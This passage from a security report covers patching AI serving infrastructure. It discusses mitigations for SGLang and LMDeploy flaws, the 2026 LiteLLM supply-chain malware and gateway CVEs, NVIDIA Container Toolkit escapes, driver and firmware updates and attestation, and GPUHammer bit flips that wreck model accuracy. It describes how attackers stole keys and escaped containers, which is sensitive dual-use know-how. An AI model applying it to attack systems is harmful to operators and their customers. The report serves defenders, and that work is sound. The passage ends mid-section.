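| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-76850 | Must cover the web route, since the engine itself opens the ZeroMQ connection | Stops strangers | Works if the operator doesn't divide the work between servers | Stops the attack unless the attacker controls an approved address |
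| The weight-update route at NEAR AI | The proxy should have done this, but failed | Would probably have stopped the attack | Works if the company restarts the server to change models | Might have kept the attacker out of other systems |

Blocking ports takes the least effort of these and suits channels that only the servers in a cluster need to reach. The operator has to check from outside that the port is closed, because SGLang's broker ignored its own address setting. A firewall is too coarse for web routes, since the control routes and the chat route may share a port. A proxy can instead forward only the few routes that customers use and delete fields they don't need, such as the one that carries code for a custom logit processor.

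A key protects only the channels that check it. SGLang's web key did not protect the broker, which accepted connections without a key. Operators also have to set both SGLang's ordinary key and its administrator's key, because of the flaw that leaks keys when only the administrator's key is set. On a public service, every paying customer has a valid key, so control routes need a separate one that customers never receive.

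Limits on outgoing connections are most useful as a second barrier. An inference server needs to contact its storage, its gateway, its monitoring service and the other servers that run the same model. At NEAR AI, a rule that allowed only these connections could have blocked the path to the Private Chat system and the older agents. It would not have protected the requests on the server itself, because an intruder who controls the engine can read them and perhaps send them out inside an ordinary answer.

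Operators can also repair open-source software themselves. Cullen's patch made the broker listen on localhost, which took about two lines of code and stopped attacks from other machines. The patch also switched messages to msgpack, but it fell back to pickle whenever msgpack could not read one. An attacker could trigger the fallback by sending pickle data, so the switch to msgpack gave little protection on its own.

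LMCache and SGLang's expert backup have to communicate with other machines, so they cannot listen only on localhost. An operator would need an HMAC check or an encrypted tunnel between the servers. CERT/CC also suggested turning off `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, but the maintainers had not finished replacing pickle, so an operator would have to test whether every feature still worked. A team that changes the code must reapply its changes to each new version until an official fix arrives. Its vulnerability scanner will probably keep raising alarms, because the team's changes don't alter the version number.

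Shutting down the service is the last resort. NEAR AI shut down Private Chat, which was easy because it had already retired the product. A company earning $10,000 a day from generating images with SGLang would have lost $270,000 by closing for the 27 days between Orca's publication and the confirmed fix. A firewall rule would have blocked outside attacks within the hour, and closing for that hour would have been reasonable. A longer shutdown makes sense only when no other control covers the flaw, for example if a company has to accept custom logit processors from customers it cannot vet. Even then, it could first switch off that option or move the model to another engine.

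## LiteLLM and updates that carry malware

SGLang's users often had a public warning but no fix to install. Users of LiteLLM, an open-source LLM gateway, could usually install a fix, but in March and October 2026 attackers put malware into new versions of the program. Some companies exposed their keys by updating within hours of a release, and others by running versions with known flaws.

### What a gateway holds

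A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can route its applications' requests through a gateway instead of giving each application a separate key for each provider. The gateway issues each application a virtual key, which it can limit to certain models or a monthly budget. It replaces the virtual key with the provider's real one before forwarding a request. The applications never handle the providers' keys, so a careless developer cannot leak them.

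The gateway has to hold all of those keys. According to Microsoft (2026), an intruder may also find the master key that controls the gateway, the virtual keys, the password to its database and the rules for each group of users. A thief with a provider's key can run expensive models at the owner's expense, which security companies call LLMjacking. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as "Tier-0" systems, a category for the few servers whose loss endangers everything else.

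### How malware got into two versions in March

LiteLLM's developers used an automated system to test their code, scan it for vulnerabilities and publish new versions. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how that system failed. The scanning step used Trivy, an open-source security scanner, without specifying a version, so it ran a copy attackers had already altered. All the steps shared one environment, which permanently held the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so the altered scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded their own packages directly to PyPI.

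LiteLLM's developers were therefore victims of an unpinned update before their users were. Akamai found the same pattern in attacks on tools from the security company Checkmarx and on a package from Telnyx, a communications company. The attackers used credentials stolen from one project to break into the next. Integrity360 attributes the LiteLLM attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. PyPI published an analysis of an earlier attack on another AI package, Ultralytics, which is popular for image recognition.

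The first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's server code and ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` file, which Python reads every time it starts. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was therefore enough to trigger the malware.

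The malware searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes two further stages, in which the malware spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor that could run more code later.

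Accounts differ on how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. PyPI normally serves about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, or 68,000 in 40 minutes, so the longer period fits the download count better.

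Many of those downloads came from automated systems, so 119,000 is not the number of victims. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a later estimate that more than 2,500 organisations may have been affected. Some had never chosen to install LiteLLM, which AI agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy install automatically. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker container were safe because its developers had specified the exact version of every package inside it.

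The quick discovery was partly luck. According to Trend Micro, a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash the machine, which users noticed immediately. Malware that didn't crash machines might have stayed available for download longer.

### A signed malicious release in October

After March, LiteLLM's developers separated the steps of their build system, replaced permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones and began signing their containers. On 21 October, attackers used the improved system to publish version 1.107.0, which also stole credentials. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the official system built and signed this version. A signature check would therefore have accepted it.

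*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a LiteLLM employee published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code. The attacker then used that token to steal tokens from two engineers.

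LiteLLM normally required a special account tied to a device in its office to approve each release. That week, the team had relaxed the rule to publish releases and fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, though with more risk of being noticed.

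The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and 44 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. This time, Docker users were at risk too. The attacker's release took over the Docker image labels, called tags, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`, so anyone who pulled an image by one of those tags in those hours received the malware.

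### Attacks on gateways with known flaws

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's server, and LiteLLM lets people test a new one by sending the command that starts it. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* explains that versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 ran any command sent by someone with a valid key. An employee with a key meant only for asking a model questions could take over the server.

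Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a security-testing company, then found a way to do it without a key. LiteLLM handles web requests with a Python library called Starlette, which did not properly check the part of a request that names the website. An attacker could use this second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, to get past LiteLLM's key check. Its severity score is only 6.5, so the patch was as easy to postpone as the one for the video decoder flaw in vLLM.

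Microsoft investigated a break-in at one LiteLLM gateway and concluded that the attackers probably used these two flaws. The attackers first read a Linux file that lists the settings of a container's main program, which here included the providers' keys, the master key and the database password. They tried three programs for sending the results out, in case some were missing or blocked.

The attackers then downloaded a program disguised as Python, deleted the scheduled tasks of rival cryptocurrency miners and prepared the processor for XMRig, the miner also found on Ray clusters. They used the database password to copy the gateway's tables of model settings and virtual keys. Finally, they added their own SSH key to the server and protected their files against deletion, so patching LiteLLM would not have removed their access or their files.

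CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its KEV catalog on 8 June, according to Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV*, and LiteLLM 1.83.7 had already fixed it. CISA added the Starlette flaw on 2 September in a batch of seven, listed in Security Arsenal's *CISA KEV Alert* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that the batch included another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59822. Because of that flaw, when LiteLLM rejected a forged login header on its MCP address, it could fall back to an empty user account and let the request through.

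*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) summarises two more flaws, which researchers at the security company Check Point described in October. CVE-2026-35029 let any user change the gateway's settings and make it load their own code. CVE-2026-59823 let a user redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the providers' keys attached to them. The fixes were months old by then. PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* cites an earlier advisory that lists 1.83.0 as the first version safe from the settings flaw.

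| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029, changing settings | Any account | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271, running commands | Any valid key, or none on servers with the Starlette flaw | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823, redirecting requests | Any account | 1.83.9 |
| Three flaws found by Obsidian Security | An ordinary user's account | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-59822, skipping the key check for tools | Nothing | 1.84.0 |

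An operator who made one emergency upgrade in June and stopped at 1.83.7 was still vulnerable to the flaws in the last three rows. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warned that 1.83.7 was still exposed to the Obsidian flaws, which together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code.

A gateway loads no model weights, so it restarts quickly, and a second copy can handle requests in the meantime. Operators who were months behind therefore cannot blame the long reloads that complicate vLLM upgrades. Updating does not replace the example master key, `sk-1234`, so owners who left it in place had to choose a new one themselves. In September, Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways on the internet accepted the example key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*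 (2026).

### How long to wait before updating

The malicious versions were dangerous for hours, while the known flaws stayed dangerous for as long as an operator ran an old version. A machine's risk depended heavily on how often it fetched the newest version. The next table uses the time the malicious versions were on PyPI, 2 hours 32 minutes in March and 1 hour 44 minutes in October, and assumes that each machine fetched the newest version at random times.

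| How often the machine fetched the newest version | Chance of receiving malware at least once |
|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% |
| Every day | 17% |
| Every week | 2.5% |
| Every month | 0.6% |

Automated build systems were at the greatest risk because many reinstall packages on every run. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March did not specify a version. An administrator who upgraded by hand once a week was unlikely to be hit by either attack and was never more than a week behind on fixes.

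PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any package published in, for example, the last three days. The installer uv already had such a setting in April, and pip, the standard installer, was about to get one. A one-day cooldown would have avoided all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, but three days allows for malware that takes longer to find.

A cooldown works only if somebody examines new packages during the wait. If all users waited, none would see their machines crash on the first day. Companies that scan new packages automatically could do much of the checking instead. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that its tools blocked the March versions within seconds, though Sonatype sells those tools. Malware that stayed inactive for a week might get past both the scanners and the cooldown.

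Waiting to update also leaves known flaws unpatched. Attackers can begin using a new flaw within days, and a three-day wait would use up all of CISA's shortest deadline for federal agencies. The evidence from LiteLLM is less alarming. CVE-2026-59822 became public on 8 July, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), and CISA listed it 56 days later. But attacks may have started well before the listing, so the 56-day gap does not prove that a short wait was safe.

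An operator deciding when to install a single security fix can compare the chance that the update is malicious with the chance of an attack through the old flaw, because either event would end with stolen keys. If the new version has a 1% chance of being malicious, and an internet-facing gateway has a 5% chance of being attacked through the flaw in the next three days, updating immediately is safer. If only a few trusted employees can reach the gateway, the chance of an attack might be 0.1%, and waiting is safer. Nobody has good measurements of either probability, but operators can often decide based on whether strangers can reach the gateway.

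This is why security fixes need a separate fast route. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, apply a cooldown to ordinary updates but skip it for security updates by default, according to PyPI. A published advisory, rather than the release notes, should trigger the fast route, because an attacker can write "urgent security fix" in the notes of a malicious release.

Operators who take the fast route also do not have to install the newest version. An operator who first read about Check Point's findings in mid-October could have installed 1.84.0, which had been public for at least three months and fixed every LiteLLM flaw in the table. A gateway configured to follow the newest version would have received 1.107.0 a week later.

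Developers can help by adding fixes to older releases. On 26 November, the security company VulnCheck listed three more LiteLLM flaws as exploited. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) gives fixed versions in several release lines, including 1.88.6 and 1.90.7, so a team on 1.90 could install a small fix without taking all the changes in later releases. Developers then have more releases to build and approve. LiteLLM's team had relaxed its approval rule in October, partly to publish such fixes faster.

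Operators can sometimes protect a system faster by blocking the vulnerable feature than by updating. For CVE-2026-42271, they could block the web addresses used for testing MCP tools, which customers do not need, and install the new version a few days later.

### Which defences would have helped

| Defence | Malicious versions in March and October | Attacks on unpatched gateways |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Prevent installation | Prolong the danger if nobody updates the pin |
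| Hashes | Also detect a changed file with the same version number | No effect |
| Three-day cooldown | Prevents installation | Adds up to three days, unless security fixes skip it |
| Private package mirror | Prevents installation if new versions wait for approval | Delays fixes if approval is slow |
| Software inventory | Finds affected machines afterwards | Finds vulnerable machines beforehand |
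| Limits on outgoing connections | Block the upload of stolen keys | Block most of the theft and the mining |
| Key rotation | Makes stolen keys useless | Makes stolen keys useless |

Pinning a version means specifying an exact number, such as `litellm==1.82.6`, instead of fetching the newest one. As in a vLLM build, the pins have to cover every dependency too, since any of them could carry malware. Tools such as uv can record every version in a lock file, with a hash of each download, so that the installation stops if someone has replaced a file. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common way to record versions, leaves out the hashes.

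Docker tags need the same treatment because the publisher can point a tag, even `main-stable`, at a different image at any time. An operator can instead specify the image's digest, a hash that always refers to the same contents.

Pinned versions become dangerous when people forget to review them. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later one. Version 1.82.6 had no malware, but both it and 1.83.0, the first release after the attack, contained CVE-2026-42271. An operator who followed the advice and never returned to it avoided the malware but remained vulnerable to the second attack. Every pin therefore needs an owner and a review date.

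A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. Build systems download from the mirror, and staff or an automatic scanner decide which new versions enter it. A mirror that copies everything from PyPI immediately would have passed on the malware. Mirrors also keep old versions available in an emergency. HackerNoon reported that nobody could download any version of LiteLLM from PyPI while it was quarantined there in March. But a mirror is one more server to patch. CISA has listed exploited flaws in JFrog's Artifactory, which many companies use as a mirror (The Hacker News, *CISA Adds 5 Actively Exploited Artifactory, ScreenConnect, and RouterOS Flaws to KEV*, 2026).

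An inventory records which software versions are on each machine. It would not have stopped any of these attacks, but after a warning it shows whether the company has the affected software. It needs to include dependencies, because a list of products that staff chose would have missed LiteLLM inside an agent framework and Starlette inside LiteLLM. It also needs a history, because a build system may have installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:00, leaked its keys, and deleted the machine at 11:05. LiteLLM published scripts that search old build logs for such cases.

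Limits on outgoing connections suit a gateway particularly well because it needs to contact only its database and a few model providers. The malware's upload address would not have been on the list of allowed destinations. Operators also have to filter DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, because attackers can hide small amounts of data in the names they look up.

### Why removing the package is not enough

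A stolen key works from any computer until its owner revokes it, so deleting the malicious package doesn't stop a thief from using the key. In October, attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud keys within about four and a half hours of the malicious upload to see which AI models the accounts could use. An administrator who reinstalled LiteLLM that afternoon but didn't revoke the keys would have removed the malware from the server while leaving the cloud account open to the attackers.

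Key rotation means creating a new key, moving every program to it and revoking the old one. In a planned rotation, both keys can work for a day or two so that nothing breaks. After a theft, that overlap gives the attacker more time to use the stolen key, so a company may have to accept a short outage.

With a gateway, a company that has five providers and 200 applications can replace the providers' keys in one place without touching the applications. But if the attackers also copied the virtual keys, as they may have done in the break-in that Microsoft investigated, all 200 applications need new ones. The company must also replace the master key, the database password and any other credentials the machine could reach, including the SSH keys on a developer's laptop.

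The October malware also used a `.pth` file, so it ran whenever Python started, including when a user ran pip. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, therefore tells users to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM with pip. Users should also wait until the machine is clean before creating new keys. Microsoft found a server running RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with AI, where attackers had added code that copied each provider's key as an administrator entered it. Replacing the keys on that server would have given the attackers the new ones. If attackers may have left a backdoor, rebuilding the server from a trusted image is safer than searching for every altered file.

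The company then has to confirm that the old keys no longer work. LiteLLM's team had put the exposed master key on a list for revocation in May, but the key still gave access to the platform, which a single test would have shown.

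## Drivers, container tools and hardware beneath the model server

Several defences in earlier sections assume that hostile code will stay inside a container. For example, a team opens a suspicious model file in one, or a cloud company gives each customer a separate one. On a GPU server, this assumption depends on the software that connects the container to the GPU, and that software has full rights on the host machine. Below it are the driver, the firmware and the memory chips, and flaws are generally harder to fix in the lower layers.

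### How a container reaches the GPU

NVIDIA's driver has two main parts. One runs inside the host's Linux kernel and controls the GPU. The other is a set of libraries that programs load to communicate with the kernel part. Both parts normally need the same version number. A container shares the host's kernel but brings its own files, so its builder cannot know which library version it will need.

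The NVIDIA Container Toolkit supplies the right version of the driver libraries when the container starts. Wiz describes how this works with Docker, a common program for running containers. Docker passes the container's definition to the toolkit, which adds a hook, an extra program to run during start-up. The hook makes the GPU and the host's driver libraries available inside the container. The host applies the container's full restrictions and starts its main program only after the hook has run.

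The hook runs on the host with administrator rights and handles files from the container image before most of the restrictions apply. If a customer supplied the image, a mistake in the hook can give that customer control of the host, including the models, prompts and keys of every other customer on the machine.

### Four flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Wiz reported a vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024. The toolkit checked the locations of some files in the container before using them, and a malicious image could change what those locations referred to between the check and the use. This could make the host's whole file system appear inside the container, which let the attacker take over the machine. NVIDIA released a patched version on 26 September.

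NVIDIA's September patch for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete. Trend Micro's researchers found a way around it while studying it in October, as they explain in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The bypass has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359. An operator who had upgraded promptly in September was therefore still vulnerable, but a scanner that checked only for CVE-2024-0132 would have reported the machine as fixed.

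Wiz demonstrated another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at a hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, one of the toolkit's hooks inherited settings from the container image, and a hostile image could use them to load its own code into the hook. The attack took three lines in the file that defines the image. NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later, on 15 July.

| Flaw | CVSS score | Published | Affected versions | Version with the fix |
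|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | 26 September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Early 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4, unless the operator turns on an optional feature |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | 15 July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | 8.5 | 1 July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes the newest flaw in the table, another gap between checking something and using it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no mitigation that meets the company's criteria, but Red Hat already ships the fixed version.

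The first three flaws involved code for CUDA compatibility. A container may include newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver supports, and compatibility libraries inside the container can make them work with the older driver. This is convenient for operators who seldom update their drivers, but it meant the toolkit did more work on untrusted files while running with administrator rights.

Kubernetes users often install the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, but sources disagree on which Operator versions are safe from CVE-2025-23266. The Hacker News (2025) names 25.3.1 as the fixed version, while Wiz lists it as affected. But Wiz also tells users of versions before 25.3.1 to install toolkit 1.17.8 separately, which suggests that 25.3.1 includes it. Administrators can instead check the toolkit's version on each machine. For the 2026 flaw, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists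 GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected.

### Who was exposed, and what they could do

Wiz estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. That figure counts environments with the vulnerable toolkit installed. The share that an attacker could break into must be smaller, because the attacker's image has to run on the machine first. Wiz, which sells cloud security, reported no attacks by criminals. But while studying the 2024 flaw, its researchers found several cloud providers where they could exploit it, and in some cases they could have taken over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

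Wiz advises operators to start by patching the machines that run container images from customers or public sites. The rule in earlier sections, to start with servers that can be reached from the internet, doesn't work here because a machine with no public address can still download and run a malicious image. A company that builds all its own images has more time, although one of its developers could still be tricked into running a malicious one.

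Operators who could not upgrade immediately in July 2025 could disable the vulnerable hook with one line in a settings file, but containers that relied on the compatibility libraries might then stop working. The Container Device Interface, another way of connecting containers to GPUs, avoided the 2024 flaw. However, using it exposed toolkit versions before 1.17.5 to the July 2025 flaw, which did not otherwise affect them.

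The toolkit itself is easy to upgrade because it runs while a container starts, so an administrator can usually replace it without stopping model servers that are already running. Avoiding downtime would hardly explain why an operator still had version 1.17.7 months later.

For the longer term, Wiz advises treating containers as a weak barrier and putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers. An attacker who escaped a container would then control only the virtual machine they had already rented. Even gVisor, Google's tool for isolating containers more strictly, did not fully contain the 2024 flaw. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine makes it harder to share one GPU among many small jobs, so some capacity sits idle.

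### When driver fixes arrive

NVIDIA issued security bulletins for its GPU driver in July 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, according to Dassault Systèmes' *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) and two unofficial copies of NVIDIA's notices, *2025 Bulletins* and *NVIDIA Product Security*. These dates suggest a quarterly routine, though NVIDIA promises no fixed schedule. Since October 2026 it has also published bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats, so operators can match them against an inventory automatically.

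Bulletins for other parts of the same servers arrive in between. In 2026, NVIDIA fixed flaws in its network cards on 28 July (AhnLab, *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products*, 2026). It released fixes for its Triton inference server and its network switches on 18 August (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)*, 2026), and for the software that manages the network between GPU servers a week later (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)*, 2026). An operator who restarted machines separately for each bulletin would have had three rounds of maintenance in four weeks, so it makes sense to combine the less urgent updates.

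Some driver flaws matter most to providers, such as one in the October 2025 bulletins that let a customer's virtual machine attack the Virtual GPU Manager, the host software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* describes a 2026 flaw in both the Linux driver and that manager that makes them use memory after freeing it. Customers who rent a virtual machine have to update the driver in it themselves, while the provider updates the manager.

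### Matching the driver to everything above it

A newer driver normally runs programs built for older versions of CUDA, so a team can often update the driver without changing anything else. Running programs built for a newer version of CUDA on an older driver is riskier, as with vLLM's switch to CUDA 13.

AWS's *Release Notes Archive* shows how many software versions have to work together. One machine image, a ready-made disk from which customers start servers, combined driver 560.35.03 with CUDA 12.5, TensorFlow 2.18, a particular version of NCCL (NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs) and several other components. It also contained a fabric manager, which sets up the switches between GPUs. The fabric manager had the same version number as the driver. If someone updates only the driver on a server with such switches, its GPU programs may fail to start.

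Even a supplier's tested set can have compatibility problems. AWS released an image with PyTorch 2.5 in November 2024 that did not support two of AWS's own types of GPU server because of a CUDA incompatibility. AWS added support for one of them 48 days later. Software companies may also approve only certain drivers. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, listed compatible drivers for the July 2025 bulletin on 3 September, at least a month after NVIDIA's fix. A customer who needed Dassault's support would have had to wait for the list or run an unapproved driver.

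Sometimes an operator can avoid an upgrade by deleting the vulnerable part. AWS dealt with flaws listed in a February 2025 CUDA bulletin by removing two tools from its images. The tools inspect compiled GPU programs, and a server that only answers requests doesn't need them.

### Installing the driver and checking the links

A driver update interrupts more of a server's work than the engine upgrades described earlier. Suppose a server has eight GPUs and runs four copies of a model, each on two GPUs. An engine upgrade can replace one copy at a time, but a driver update stops all four.

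The administrator first drains the server. Every program that uses a GPU, including monitoring tools, then has to stop because Linux cannot unload a driver that is still in use. The administrator installs the new driver and the matching fabric manager, then usually reboots, which also activates any waiting kernel update. If the kernel has changed, the driver's kernel module must match the new kernel.

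If draining takes 5 minutes, installing and rebooting 15, checking 10 and reloading the models 5, each server is out of service for 35 minutes. A company that updates 100 servers five at a time needs 20 rounds, or 11 hours and 40 minutes. A training job spread across all 100 servers has to stop at a checkpoint instead, as discussed in the section on NIST's overlay.

The checks start with whether all eight GPUs appear, report the new version and have kept their settings. The team then has to measure the connections between them, because a GPU can pass every test by itself and still exchange data slowly with its neighbours. A common test makes the GPUs add up a block of data that each of them holds. If they pass pieces around a ring, the time is roughly

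t = 2(n − 1)/n × S/B

where n is the number of GPUs, S the size of the block and B the speed of the slowest link. With eight GPUs, 10 gigabytes and links of 400 gigabytes a second, the test should take about 44 milliseconds. If one link has fallen back to half speed after the update, the result is 88 milliseconds, even though the other links are fine. The team should record the normal result before the update so that it has something to compare.

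### Why live patching does not help

Linux distributors can fix many kernel flaws without a reboot. A live patch loads a corrected version of a function into memory and redirects the running kernel to it. Operators of ordinary servers use live patches to fix urgent flaws immediately and postpone the restart.

Live-patching services normally cover only the distributor's own kernel, and NVIDIA supplies the GPU driver separately. Updating that driver also means changing more than its kernel part. Every running GPU program has already loaded the old driver libraries into memory, and newer GPUs run driver firmware on a small processor of their own. Redirecting a few kernel functions, as live patching does, would leave the libraries and firmware at the old version, and a mismatch can stop new GPU programs from starting.

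NVIDIA has published the source code for the kernel part of its GPU driver, so someone could in principle write a live patch for a small flaw there. They would have to leave the driver's interfaces and data structures unchanged and test the patch on each supported kernel and GPU. For now, operators who use live patching still need regular restarts to update the GPU driver, and a report that the kernel is fully patched doesn't cover that driver.

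### Cloud customers and owners of hardware

Large cloud providers sometimes learn of a flaw before the public does. Wiz withheld the details of CVE-2024-0132 for months so that NVIDIA and the providers could deal with the flaw. A company with its own servers gets no early notice, but it can install a fix as soon as NVIDIA publishes one.

Customers of a provider may not have to wait long either. AWS released an image for its Kubernetes service with toolkit 1.16.2, and its version number is dated 28 September 2024, two days after NVIDIA's bulletin. For the flaw of July 2025, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) also appeared two days after the bulletin. But existing servers kept the old toolkit until customers upgraded them or started new ones from the new image, so in both cases customers caused most of any longer delay. Other suppliers' dates are harder to interpret. Cybersecurity Help's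 *SB20260216175* (2026) records a SUSE package that fixed CVE-2024-0132 in February 2026, almost 17 months after NVIDIA's patch, though SUSE may have fixed other packages earlier.

Providers often update the layers beneath a virtual machine without announcing it, and customers can do little except ask for the update dates or switch providers. Organizations that own their hardware can schedule updates themselves, but they need the staff, spare machines and the supplier's update tools.

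### Firmware and management controllers

A GPU server contains many small computers besides the main one. Its motherboard, its eight GPUs, the switches between them and its network cards all have their own firmware, which can add up to more than 20 pieces. The most powerful of these small computers is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, watch its temperature, install an operating system and update other firmware, even when the main processor is off.

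An attacker who controls the BMC can do all of that too. In January 2024, NVIDIA published a high-severity bulletin for the BMC on its BlueField DPUs and a critical one covering 11 flaws in its DGX H100 and A100 servers. A DPU used to watch a server for malware also needs patches, as the July 2026 fixes for BlueField hardware show.

Ordinary vulnerability scanners check package lists, which do not include firmware. An administrator can query the BMC for firmware versions or use each manufacturer's own tool, but some components do not report a version. A reported version does not prove what is installed, since malicious firmware can return the version number of the genuine release. A complete inventory therefore requires several tools, and some entries may have to be accepted without verification.

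Malware in firmware survives a reinstall of the operating system because it is stored in chips on the circuit boards, not on the disk. Malware in motherboard firmware also starts before the operating system, so it can alter the newly installed copy as it loads. Firmware is a greater worry for rented physical servers than for virtual machines because a previous customer may have had full control of the hardware.

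Attestation is a way to check a machine before reusing it. A small protected part of the hardware starts first and computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it. A security chip combines the results in order:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Changing any program changes every later value, and software cannot set the chip back to an earlier value without a restart. The administrator's computer then sends the server a fresh random number, which stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number together with the final value, and the machine passes if that value matches the one expected for approved firmware. Recent data-centre GPUs can sign similar measurements of their own firmware.

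Between customers, a careful provider also rewrites the firmware from a trusted copy, resets the BMC's accounts and passwords, wipes the disks, and returns the server to service only if it passes attestation. Each firmware update changes the values that attestation expects, so someone has to keep the list of those values current. Genuine but outdated firmware will also pass unless the provider removes old versions from the list. Attestation cannot check a component that takes no measurements.

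### Flipping bits in GPU memory

A GPU's memory stores bits as tiny electric charges arranged in rows. Reading one row many times in quick succession can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. This effect, called Rowhammer, comes from the physical design of the chips. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a discrete GPU for the first time.

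The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. Its memory chips have a built-in defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours. The researchers found that it could track only 16 rows at a time in each bank, a section of the memory, so they overwhelmed it by using more. After about 30 hours on each of four banks, they had found eight bits they could flip. The same tests on an A100 and an RTX 3080 flipped none.

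Eight bits out of billions sounds harmless. To see what one could do, the researchers attacked five older image-recognition models whose weights used 16-bit numbers. Such a number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits:

value = ± 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + digits/1024)

Changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and outweighs the other terms in the calculation.

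The researchers tried four of the bit flips, making 50 attempts per model with a different weight at the vulnerable memory location each time. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit, and accuracy fell to about 0.1% or less in the worst attempt for each model. ResNet50, for example, dropped from 80.26% to as little as 0.02%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would give 0.1%. The other two flips changed only the later digits of a weight and had almost no effect.

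The published figures are for the most damaging of 50 attempts, but eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The researchers did not test large language models. They assumed that the attacker could run programs on the same GPU as the victim, that the victim used a memory manager which quickly reuses freed space, and that error correction was off.

### What error correction costs

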